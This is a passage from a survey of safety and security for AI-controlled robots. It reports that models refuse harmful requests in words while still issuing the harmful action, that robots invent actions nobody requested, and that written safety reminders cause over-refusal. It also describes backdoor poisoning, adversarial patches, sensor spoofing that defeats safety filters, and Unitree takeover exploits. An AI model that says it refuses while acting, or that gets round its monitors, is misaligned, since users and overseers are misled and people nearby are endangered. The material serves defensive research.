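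| Failure | Robots' own language models | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action module misreads the reply | 32 | 46 | 78 |
| Large model misinterprets the user | 34 | 36 | 70 |
| Large model invents an action | 664 | 576 | 1,240 |

Misreadings like the punch make up only 5.6% of the 1,388 failures, while invented actions make up 89%, so a perfect action module would not prevent most of the failures.

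The results also depended on the robot's persona, a setting for its character and way of talking. With the same 19 actions available, the K1 had no failures as "Ella" and 140 as "Alien". Its action module misread the language model 29 times, 28 of them under two other personas. A manufacturer that tests one persona therefore learns little about the others.

These counts come from a search designed to find failures, so they do not measure how often a robot moves unexpectedly in ordinary conversation. They also exclude the Go2 with its own language model, which responds to almost any input with some movement. Part of the search used hints at an action, and an owner might be pleased if a robot danced at a hint of music. One of the study's headline results, that TARS could reliably trigger up to 94% of the G1's actions, is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

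Blocking known phrases would not be enough. Ten inputs that had worked on the G1 produced the same action in 72% of repeats, and still did so in 50% after the researchers paraphrased them. The researchers did not test any mitigations.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *BadRobot* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had already found a different mismatch between words and movement. The language models in their system returned a spoken response and a list of actions in separate fields. When someone made a harmful request, a model sometimes put an apology in the response field but the harmful movement in the action field, which controlled the robot. An attack aimed at this weakness made GPT-4 Turbo produce harmful actions for 66% of requests, compared with 25% when the researchers made the requests directly. One likely reason for the mismatch is that alignment training contains far more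 ordinary language than code-like commands.

Later work found the same behaviour in software agents, which act by calling tools such as databases. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models, and all of them sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised. Blocking the calls reduced leaks of private data but did not make the models attempt fewer forbidden calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that models could issue a call first and decline the request afterwards, a timing problem that would matter even more on a robot.

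Other studies compare a model's answer in chat with its behaviour when it can act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave tools to five open models and then repeated harmful requests that the models had refused in chat. Between 10% and 52% of those requests, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call.

The evidence on robots is mixed. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five Robocurve tasks described earlier, such as stabbing a doll. Seven models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Telling the models what the objects were did not close the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol refused all of the requests in text but none when it controlled the physical robot.

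In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. Unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in simulated robot control, but the whole increase came from three open-weight models. The three closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed no measurable increase. Sun and colleagues, however, found that every model they tested, including Astra, refused less when it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and interfaces, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Both indicate that a refusal in chat is weak evidence of what a model will do with a robot. In Alt's tests, models pointed out the hazard before 73% of their unsafe actions, so many of the failures were not perception failures.

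### Comparing the remedies

The punch, the invented hug and the BadRobot refusal need different remedies. The table compares what four possible remedies could do in each case, based on reasoning rather than test results.

| Remedy | Punch from code | Invented hug | Refusal with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let only a separate action field move the robot | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
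| Add a "no action" value to that field | Lets the model return code without moving | Helps if the model uses it | Helps if the model uses it |
| Compare the movement with the model's reply | May catch it | No effect | Can catch it |
| Compare the movement with the user's request | Can catch it | Can catch it | No effect |

The last row has a gap because the BadRobot user did ask for the harmful movement. Safeguards therefore have to check both that the user requested a movement and that the movement is acceptable.

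A typed command format creates the separate action field. It specifies which commands exist and what values each may contain, and the robot ignores everything else in the reply. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) tested such a format on a physical robot arm that pours and moves objects. The software rejects a command if a field is missing, a value such as the tilt angle is out of range, or the named object isn't in the scene. It then checks the planned motion for collisions. If the user's request is ambiguous, the language model can look for more information or ask a question, but it can't move the arm. If the ambiguity remains, the task stops.

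The arm succeeded in up to 80% of trials on the pouring tasks and 90% on a grasp-and-place task, with ten trials per task. These results show that a robot can still do useful work with a strict format. They do not measure how many unrequested movements the format prevents, although it would keep code in a spoken reply from passing as a command.

A correctly formatted command can still be wrong. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) used typed plans to control 20 simulated robots. In one session, the operator asked for a column, but the language model's plan placed the robots side by side. The plan passed the format check, and the robots took up the wrong formation. An invented hug would also pass a format check, because "hug" is a valid command.

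The plans in that system can also contain an "idle" command, which tells the robots to do nothing and can give a reason. Without such an option, a strict format may cause unwanted actions. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that sends an invalid answer back to the model and asks for a valid object containing an action name. If the user was only chatting, the model needs a valid way to answer that no action is needed.

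A model may not choose a "no action" option even when it has one. The typical system prompt that Huang and colleagues describe has separate speech and action fields and instructs the model to enter "None" if a request is ambiguous or unsafe. If the tested robots used similar prompts, their models invented hundreds of actions despite having this option. The prompt also cannot make the action module ignore the speech field, so engineers have to enforce the separation in the module itself. Doing nothing also has a drawback, since *CATWAY* (2026) cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

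Zhang and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares the model's reply with its actions. On the small open model LLaVA-1.5, it reduced the success rate of the refuse-but-act attack from 36% to 21%. It reduced the success rate of an attack that reworded harmful requests to sound innocent only from 60% to 58%. The safeguard measures similarity of meaning, so it might also miss the G1's punch, because the code in the reply contained the name of the movement.

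Comparing actions with the user's request is the most promising remedy for invented actions, but it has the least evidence behind it. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested a related check, in which a model is asked, before the robot moves, whether it should carry out the instruction. The model could recognise a hazard when asked, but the normal control loop did not include this question. The test covered one model and one robot, and the check applies to the instruction, not the movement that an action module later selects. For a companion robot, a practical compromise might be to allow waves and nods freely but require a direct request and a confirmation for punches and jumps.

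### Robots with a single model

A flat VLA doesn't write a reply for another module to translate, so it can't make the robot punch by misreading code in a reply. But systems that pair a planner with a VLA, such as Google's, have a similar interface between the two. The Gemini results above don't show how often the VLA's actions fail to match the planner's output in such systems, because the researchers connected Google's planner to Unitree's controllers instead of Google's VLA.

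*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found that single-model VLAs can also start tasks that nobody requested. It argues that a robot should hold still by default when it has no instruction or cannot carry one out. None of the four approaches the paper examined gave the model a representation of whether anyone had asked it to act.

A VLA that writes out its reasoning can also make movements that don't match it. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this reasoning-action misalignment. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most failures in their simulated tasks came from movements that did not follow a correct written plan. Their method generates several possible movements, simulates the results and uses a second model to choose the one that best matches the plan. This raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks. It would not stop an invented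 action, because the action would already be in the plan.

Even an explanation that matches the movement may not be the reason for it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026). Further training often improved the predicted path even when the stated reasoning stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding consistency made the reasoning match the scene and the path more closely, but the researchers note that a model can write a consistent explanation without using it to compute the path.

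## Models that turn images directly into motion, and the filters on their actions

A flat vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction straight into motion, so there is no plan to check. An input filter can still examine the user's instruction, and platform security can still protect the network. For everything else, engineers have to change the model, monitor its internal activations, or check the motion commands it produces. Liu and colleagues list the lack of ways to observe a VLA's decisions as an open problem in the field.

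### Altered images and poisoned training data

The camera is an obvious entry boundary. The hospital robot read its notice correctly but gave it too much authority, whereas an altered image makes the VLA choose the wrong movement without giving it any false instruction. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed pattern against a real robot arm running OpenVLA, an open model that many of these studies use. With the pattern in view, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

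Cleaning up the images by compressing or blurring them gave only limited protection against one group of these attacks, according to *Detect and Suppress* (2026). *CertVLA* (2026) says that a defence that works against known attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

Training data is the other main entry point for attackers. VLAs learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot performing a task, often under a person's remote control. Someone who contaminates the demonstrations can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the camera sees a particular trigger. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the demonstrations for the model OpenVLA-OFT. On one set of simulated tasks, the trigger made the robot complete the attacker's task instead of the user's in 86.4% of attempts. The robot might,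 for example, pick up and place a cup when the user has asked for a bowl. Without the trigger, the model completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, compared with a published 97.6% for a clean version, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary tasks would probably not notice the difference.

Besides poisoning 1% of the data, the researchers controlled how the model learned from the demonstrations. Across four models, their attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack, which used ordinary training on the same share of poisoned data. The result therefore applies more to a malicious supplier of finished models than to a stranger who slips a few poisoned recordings into a shared dataset.

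Robot owners cannot easily detect either. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that users cannot audit the pipelines that supply their VLAs. A company may download a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) from one organisation and adapt it with recordings from another. Poison can also spread through artificial training data. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* describes how a poisoned video generator could produce many bad demonstrations and so contaminate models that were never exposed to the original attack.

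A manufacturer could verify every software package on a robot and still install a poisoned model. Gong and colleagues classify a tampered ROS 2 security package under the robot's supporting infrastructure, but a backdoored checkpoint under the model itself. A digital signature on the checkpoint would show who released it and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether the training data was clean.

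### Training the model to avoid hazards

Aligning a language model is mostly about what it agrees to do, but a VLA must also learn to move without breaking things, which is hard to write down as a list of forbidden requests. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this by trial and error in simulated homes. The robot received a reward for completing a task and a penalty for each safety violation, such as repeated collisions in a tight corner, damage to fragile objects near the target, or contact with a lit stove.

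The training looks for the model settings θ that solve:

maximise J_r(θ), subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and b the permitted cost. In practice, the software maximises J_r − λJ_c, where λ sets how heavily violations count. It adjusts λ during training, raising it while J_c exceeds b.

In the hardest task, the robot had to find an object somewhere in the home and pick it up. The average violation score per run was 8.1, compared with 43.4 for a model that other researchers had trained for task success alone. Task success was slightly higher, at 63.7% compared with 60.5%. Across all three tasks, the total violation score was 84% lower.

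An average of 8.1 violations per run is still high for a robot in someone's kitchen. The limit b applies to this average, and an average of eight could mean eight violations in every run or eighty in one run out of ten. Zhang and colleagues found that severe incidents also became much rarer, but the constraint does not require that.

With *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tried to correct this weakness. During training, a second network called a safety critic estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current position. If so, the VLA learns only from the task reward; otherwise, it learns only how to get back to safety. The critic learns from a vision-language model that scores each camera image on criteria such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

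ShieldVLA had a lower violation cost than SafeVLA in all five test environments. Tayal and Nambi give an average reduction of 57%, but the individual reductions range from 21% to 74% and average 47%. The share of runs in which the robot reached its goal without any violation was 13 percentage points higher on average, but it was only 45% for a robot arm reaching past a single obstacle.

Both projects used simulation, and Tayal and Nambi name tests on physical robots as a next step. Part of the reason for using simulation is that physical trials are expensive and a robot exploring unsafe behaviour can do real damage, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of this cost and danger by training the VLA inside a video model that predicts the results of its actions, including collisions.

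A model can also get a low violation cost by barely moving. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compared six training methods on a simulated racing route, and no model completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test runs. The methods with the lowest costs were largely those whose vehicles moved least, with a correlation of 0.98 between cost and distance travelled. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA completed more tasks than the models they replaced, so inactivity does not explain their results, but safety scores alone could not have shown this.

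Safety training has a structural weakness against attackers, because an image that deceives the VLA also deceives its only safeguard. When Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting of the scenes, ShieldVLA's cost for the find-and-fetch task rose from 5.5 to 7.2, and SafeVLA's rose from 9.0 to 12.7. Those changes were much milder than a pattern designed to mislead the model. Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* describes a dormant phase in which the backdoor's hidden association survives training and passes validation on clean data.

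### Monitoring the model's internal state

A VLA's intermediate calculations contain information about the task. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads these calculations just before the model turns them into motion. To prepare it, they collected concepts such as "bowl", "knife" and "gasoline" from the training tasks and had a language model write sentences about each one. They ran the sentences through the VLA and recorded the pattern of numbers that each concept produced. The language model also gave each concept a harm weight between 0 and 1.

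While the robot works, the monitor estimates how strongly each harmful concept is present and adds up a score:

s = Σ wᵢ|zᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the harm weight of concept i and zᵢ is its strength in the model's current state. If the score s exceeds a threshold, which Wen and colleagues set at 0.85, the monitor weakens the most harmful concepts by 60% and lets the model continue. In an invented example, "gasoline" has a weight of 0.9 and a strength of 0.8, and "stove" has a weight of 0.4 and a strength of 0.5. The score is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, so the monitor reduces the strength of "gasoline" from 0.8 to 0.32.

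Wen and colleagues tested the monitor on household tasks with an added hazard, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove or a metal mug in a microwave. Without a safeguard, OpenVLA carried out 84.7% of these hazardous instructions and completed 78.6% of ordinary tasks, so it showed no sign of refusing anything. With the monitor, it carried out only 7.8% of the hazardous instructions and still completed 75.8% of the ordinary tasks. A written safety reminder in the instruction was less effective, as OpenVLA still carried out 41.2% of the hazardous instructions and completed only 67.4% of the ordinary tasks.

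The monitor detects only hazards that its designers anticipated. When Wen and colleagues used concepts from a different benchmark, 27.6% of harmful instructions succeeded, compared with 10.9% with concepts made for the test. The monitor may also raise false alarms, because its sentences about gasoline include harmless ones, such as moving a can away from a heater. It therefore partly measures whether gasoline is involved at all. A garage robot that handles fuel every day would be a harder test than the ordinary household tasks.

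After a concept is weakened, the robot arm also keeps moving instead of stopping. Its movement is now based on altered numbers, with no guarantee that it is safe. Wen and colleagues say that their monitor does not cover perception failures or unstable control, so it does not address false camera images.

Other monitors look for signs of an attack instead of harmful concepts. TrustVLA measures uncertainty at many points inside the model, because a backdoor trigger leaves a recognisable trace there. *Detect and Suppress* changes the model's internal representations when an adversarial pattern affects them, but not the images or the trained weights. All of these methods must read the model's internal state, and SAFE-Dict and *Detect and Suppress* must also change it. A company that rents a closed model would therefore depend on the provider to install them, as with the Pinpoint filter.

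### A speed limit near a person

An action filter needs much less access, because it works on the commands that leave the model. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a mathematical measure h of how much safety margin remains. It is zero or positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a person, let d be the distance between them and d_min the smallest acceptable distance:

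h = d − d_min

The filter has to keep h from falling below zero. Stopping the robot once h reaches zero would be too late, because a fast robot needs room to slow down. The barrier condition therefore limits how quickly the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin gets smaller:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α, measured per second, sets how cautious the filter is. Since d_min is fixed, h changes at the same rate as d. If the robot and the person approach each other at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. Substituting this into the condition gives:

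−v ≥ −α(d − d_min)

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

For d = 1.2 m, d_min = 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the speed limit is 1 × (1.2 − 0.5) = 0.7 m/s. If the VLA commands 1 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.7 m/s. A command of 0.4 m/s passes unchanged. At a distance of 0.8 m the limit is 0.3 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. A robot that always moved at the limit would halve the distance left before the 0.5 m minimum about every 0.7 seconds and never reach that minimum.

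The speed v includes the person's own movement. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot may approach at only 0.2 m/s. If they walk at 1 m/s, the robot must back away at 0.3 m/s. A robot with a wall behind it cannot do that, so no available command satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

A larger α makes the filter intervene later. With α = 10 per second, the filter allows a speed of 0.7 m/s at a margin of only 7 cm. That may suit a light arm that can stop almost instantly, but not a heavy vehicle.

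### An action filter on a robot arm

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, applied this idea to VLAs with a filter called AEGIS. It has to find the obstacle before it can calculate a margin:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector locates this object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints give its position in space.
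3. The software encloses the obstacle in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and does the same for the robot's gripper.
4. At every step, the filter compares the VLA's command with the barrier condition for the two ellipsoids.

If the command breaks the condition, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_VLA is the command from the VLA and u is the command the robot will carry out. The solution is the permitted command closest to u_VLA, so the filter changes the movement no more than necessary.

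Hu and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated trials with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The unfiltered VLA avoided collisions in 17.1% of trials, and AEGIS raised this to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered arm had often knocked over obstacles that then got in its way. The filter took 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the control cycle, but this almost certainly excludes the time the vision-language model needs to name the obstacle.

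Despite the gain elsewhere, task success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that an arm can avoid an obstacle and then fail to finish the task, because the filter has pushed it into positions that rarely occurred in the VLA's training. The model may behave erratically from those positions.

The table compares the three approaches. The figures come from different tasks and measure different kinds of harm, so they do not show which approach is safest.

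| | SafeVLA | SAFE-Dict | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Behaviour during training, nothing during use | The VLA's internal state | Motion commands and the nearest obstacle |
| Access it needs | Trained weights and a simulator | Internal state, to read and change | Commands, cameras and depth data |
| Measured safety | Violation cost per run, hardest task: 43.4 → 8.1 | Harmful instructions carried out: 84.7% → 7.8% | Runs without a collision: 17.1% → 68.9% |
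| Task success | 60.5% → 63.7% | 78.6% → 75.8% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Added delay | None | No measurable slowdown in a related test | 0.356 ms per step |

SAFE-Dict was timed during RoboPAIR attacks on a robot with a language-model planner, where a run took 312 seconds with the monitor and 328 without it. These times do not show whether the monitor is fast enough for a vision-language-action model that has to produce many commands per second.

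### What the guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the arm starts in a safe position, the software has identified and located the obstacle correctly, and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. With AEGIS, 31% of the runs still included a collision. Most of these collisions happened because the software chose the wrong object, got its position wrong or underestimated its size. The proof covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

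An attacker can make the same assumptions fail on purpose. Suppose the person is really 1.2 m away but a corrupted sensor reports 2.0 m. The filter then permits:

v ≤ 1 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 1.5 m/s

This is more than twice the true limit of 0.7 m/s. If the reading stayed at 2.0 m, a robot moving at the permitted speed would reach the person in 0.8 seconds. If the sensor instead always added 0.8 m to the true distance, the robot would slow down as it approached but still hit the person at 0.3 m/s. The filter would apply its rule correctly in both cases. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for a similar failure in learned safety checkers, where a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified.

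Besides distance, the filter depends on the robot's record of its own position, up-to-date readings, the stored values of α and d_min, and motors that carry out the corrected command. Someone who can change d_min from 0.5 m to zero can remove the minimum distance without falsifying a sensor reading.

AEGIS may also share a camera with the VLA, and one pattern in front of that camera could then mislead both. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides a safety filter with the VLA's own attention, the weighting that determines which parts of an image influence it most. This reuses what the model has already learned, but a poisoned VLA might then misdirect the filter.

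One way to check a camera image is to compare it with something the robot measures without the camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares the image with the robot's proprioception, its internal sense of its joint positions. If the joint sensors place the arm on the left and the image shows it on the right, something is wrong. One attack in the paper adds a phantom second arm to the scene. This check is useful for images of the robot itself, but joint sensors cannot show whether a person is 1.2 m or 2.0 m away.

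To catch a false distance reading, the robot needs a second distance sensor, and the designer has to decide what the filter does when the readings differ. The cautious choice is to use the shorter distance. If the camera reports 2.0 m and a laser sensor reports 1.2 m, the speed limit stays at 0.7 m/s. But an attacker who controls either sensor can then report 0.5 m and bring the robot to a halt. With three sensors, the filter can use the middle reading. If the attacker can corrupt only one sensor, the middle reading stays within the range of the other two, which protects against both collisions and forced stops.

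### Safe movements towards the wrong goal

Even with perfect sensors, an action filter could not have stopped the robot in the poisoning example from moving the cup instead of the bowl. The arm reaches for the cup, lifts it and puts it down without coming too close to anything, so h stays positive and the filter passes every command. The calculation of h includes the distance to obstacles, but not the user's instruction or the identity of the object in the gripper.

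AEGIS uses the instruction only to work out which object is an obstacle. A filter's rules could also depend on what an object is, as well as where it is. *Your Model Already Knows* cites earlier work that applied barrier functions to semantic safety constraints of this kind, which could keep a full cup away from a laptop. Such a rule would still cover only dangerous movements, so it wouldn't stop a robot from handing the cup to a thief if the movement itself was safe.

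The authorisation gate from the hospital case would be hard to add here, because a flat VLA outputs motion values that do not specify an object or a destination. A separate perception system would have to work out which object the gripper is approaching and compare it with the user's request. It could flag a mismatch only after the arm had begun to move, and it would need to distinguish a movement towards the wrong target from a detour around an obstacle.

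*TMT* (2026) attempts to detect backdoored VLAs while they run, including on tasks the detector has not encountered before. In one demonstration, the robot is instructed to put a carrot in a pot, and the trigger is an eggplant. Such a trigger is difficult to detect because a filter that looks for strange patterns in the image is unlikely to flag a vegetable in a kitchen.

An action filter also leaves a poisoned model unchanged. If the backdoor produces a movement that breaks the barrier condition, the filter corrects that movement, but the model outputs it again the next time the trigger appears. The filter doesn't stop harmful behaviour that stays within its limits. To remove the cause, the owner has to replace the checkpoint with a trusted one or repair it. *TMT* reports preliminary results for such a repair, which it calls purification. After the repair, models with three different backdoors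 completed between 91.8% and 94.6% of their tasks when no trigger was present. These figures show that the repair preserved ordinary skills but not that it removed the backdoor, and nobody can test every object that might be a trigger.

Filters are still useful because they limit the physical damage a poisoned model can do before anyone detects it. Much of the published work on defences focuses on this layer, but having a filter should not be a reason to skip checks on where the model came from.

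### Keeping the robot stopped

An attacker can also do harm by preventing movement. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a real robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers placed a printed pattern in the camera's view. The arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the pattern and stopped again when they put it back. A collision filter would not have intervened, since a motionless arm satisfies the barrier condition if nothing is approaching it.

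An attacker can use the filter itself to disrupt the robot. In the example with the person, a false reading of 0.5 m sets the speed limit to zero even if the room is empty. The attacker only needs to trigger the safeguard, which is easier when the safeguard is more sensitive.

Safeguards can also keep a robot from completing its task when there is no attacker. Tayal and Nambi also tested VisionCBF, a barrier-function method that works from camera images. In a simulated home, it cut a navigating robot's violation cost from 13.2 to 1.2, slightly lower than ShieldVLA's 1.4. But the robot reached its goal without a violation in only 24% of runs, compared with 45% with no safeguard and 68% with ShieldVLA. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with written safety reminders. On a set of multi-step household tasks, the reminder reduced task completion from 66.5% to 29.8%, largely because the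 model refused too often, while SAFE-Dict reduced it only to 59.2%. Owners may be tempted to switch off a safeguard that stops their robot this often.

Stopping is usually safe for an arm above an empty table, but designers often treat it as the safe response to any doubt. It is a poor choice for a robot that is blocking an emergency exit, holding a pan over a flame or supporting part of a person's weight. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on someone. *Physical AI* points out that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes. They also keep changing while it stands still.

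The mathematics behind ShieldVLA offers a way to test whether stopping is safe. Reachability analysis asks whether any course of action keeps the robot safe from now on, which is a stricter test than whether it is safe at this moment. In simplified form, the value of a state s is:

V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(sₜ)]

Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is negative during a violation, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The formula finds the smallest margin each policy would produce over all future time, and V is the largest of these values. Suppose a person walks at 1 m/s towards a robot 1.2 m away, and the required distance is again 0.5 m. The margin is now 0.7 m, but it will fall to zero in 0.7 seconds if the robot stands still. If moving aside would keep the margin at 0.2 m or more, then V is at least 0.2 and the situation is safe as long as the robot does move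 aside.

A stop command therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other. Designers can prepare several fallback actions, such as setting down a load, lowering the arm or backing away along a clear path, and let the filter choose one to suit the situation. These actions also depend on sensor data, so a robot that can no longer rely on its sensors may have no safe action it can take on its own. It then needs a person who can take over and a control link that the attacker has not also blocked.

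## The Unitree Go2 and weaknesses outside the model

Whoever controls a robot's wireless links, user accounts or firmware (the built-in software that runs its hardware) can often control the robot, whatever AI model it uses. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined these parts of the Unitree Go2, a relatively cheap four-legged robot popular with universities and hobbyists. They found ten weaknesses and concluded that the main risks come from the infrastructure around the model rather than the model.

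### How the researchers examined the robot

The owner of a new Go2 sets it up with a phone app, which connects over Bluetooth and gives the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. The app then registers the robot to the owner's account on Unitree's cloud service. After that, the app and the robot exchange video and motion commands over a faster live connection. The owner can also talk to the robot, which answers using a language model.

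Huang and colleagues worked through three layers:

- **Wireless set-up and control:** They recorded Bluetooth and network traffic, replayed messages and tried to log in to the robot.
- **App, cloud service and language model:** They converted the app back into readable code, altered requests to the cloud service, forged commands, and made inappropriate requests to the language model in English and Chinese.
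- **Hardware ports:** They identified the robot's ports and checked what each one gave access to.

Their list of methods also includes tests of the cameras, laser sensors and motors, but none of the ten weaknesses concerns these parts.

### Ten weaknesses and their safeguards

The table pairs each weakness with a safeguard, mostly following the study's own recommendations.

| | Weakness | What an attacker could do | Matching safeguard |
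|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All robots and apps share one encryption key | Read and forge set-up messages | A separate key for each robot |
| 2 | The first exchange between app and robot is always the same | Pose as the owner's app | A fresh challenge for each connection |
| 3 | The shared key also protects the Wi-Fi password | Join the owner's network | Temporary keys for each session |
| 4 | The app does not check the cloud server's identity | Read and alter traffic to the cloud | Certificate checks |
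| 5 | The factory login password never has to change | Take over the robot from the same network | A unique password that the owner must change |
| 6 | The model refuses some requests in English but not in Chinese | Obtain insults and unsafe dialogue | The same alignment and filters in every language |
| 7 | The app forwards commands from other apps on the phone | Steer the robot | Authenticated commands |
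| 8 | Whoever completes the set-up first becomes the owner | Claim someone else's robot | Secure ownership transfer |
| 9 | The cloud service poorly protects requests to release a robot | Remove the rightful owner | Secure ownership transfer |
| 10 | A hardware port gives open access to the firmware | Install altered software permanently | Signed firmware and a locked port |

Nine of the ten weaknesses require platform security. Only the sixth concerns the language model's behaviour, and the evidence for it is fairly thin. Huang and colleagues give example conversations but no failure rate, and the model produced insults and role-play, not dangerous movements. They suspect that English and Chinese requests pass through different filters or backup models. If so, the fault may lie in an input filter rather than in the model's alignment. They warn that a similar bypass could make a robot that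 takes spoken orders move unsafely, and they recommend separating conversation from motor control.

Some of the ten weaknesses are related. The shared key causes the first and third, makes the second worse and helps an attacker exploit the eighth. The ninth returns a robot to its unclaimed state, which lets an attacker use the eighth to claim it. Counting the first three as one fault and the two ownership problems as another leaves seven faults, one of which concerns the model.

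### Commands that bypass the model

A spoken request and a command from the app reach the Go2's motors by different paths:

- speech → language model → action module → controller → motors
- phone app → live connection → controller → motors

An input filter and an aligned model can act only on the first path. The second exists because owners want to steer the robot by hand, and on-screen joystick input needs no interpretation. An attacker who can send valid motion commands can therefore control the robot without manipulating a language model.

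The seventh weakness could let an attacker do this without stealing the owner's password. The Unitree app has a trusted connection to the robot and forwards commands from any other app on the same phone without checking which one sent them. The robot accepts these commands because they arrive through the Unitree app. The entry boundary is the phone, and the propagation path runs through the Unitree app to the controller. The app is another confused deputy, like the hospital robot that obeyed a notice.

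An action filter could still prevent a collision if it checked commands from both paths. But an attacker who uses the factory password or the firmware port can change the robot's software, including any filter that runs on the same computer. In the ground robot's formula, this attacker can first make R, the last check on the robot, fail and then send the command.

### UniPwn and Unitree's response

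In September 2025, about three months before the Go2 study appeared, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published an attack called UniPwn. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. UniPwn affected the G1 and H1 humanoids as well as the four-legged Go2 and B2. A nearby attacker could use the Bluetooth interface for Wi-Fi set-up to gain root access, meaning complete control of the robot's software. The researchers warned that an infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range without human help.

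UniPwn relied on the first two weaknesses that Huang and colleagues list, the shared key and the unchanging first exchange. Huang and colleagues describe all ten of their weaknesses as previously undocumented, but Makris had posted the key online in July. *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a disclosure by the security research group AHA!, also covers both problems.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May. According to AHA!, the company replied in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped responding, and the researchers went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not address the flaw.

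Unitree also said, according to Pandaily, that its robots work offline by default and need the user's permission to connect to the internet. Staying offline does little to prevent UniPwn, which attacks over Bluetooth. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. He added that owners would need to hack their own robots to secure them properly.

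### Later flaws in the Go2 and G1

More disclosures followed in February 2026, when Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) described two ways he and another researcher had found to take over a Go2. On firmware version 1.1.7, the robot accepted certain middleware messages without checking who had sent them. On version 1.1.11, the attack used altered data in the phone app to target the same component of the robot. Closing one entry to a vulnerable component may therefore leave others open.

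In *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, Posch (2026) reports that in May the video maker Benn Jordan demonstrated how to take over a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi set-up. This does not prove that Unitree's fixes had failed, because the same attack would work on a robot without recent updates.

In August, Laflamme published two attacks on the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid for researchers and developers. Both gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. The first required access to the robot's network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, it combined an open connection to the middleware with a flaw in the AI chatbot's software, among other weaknesses. That flaw is in how the software handles files, so better alignment of the language model would not have fixed it.

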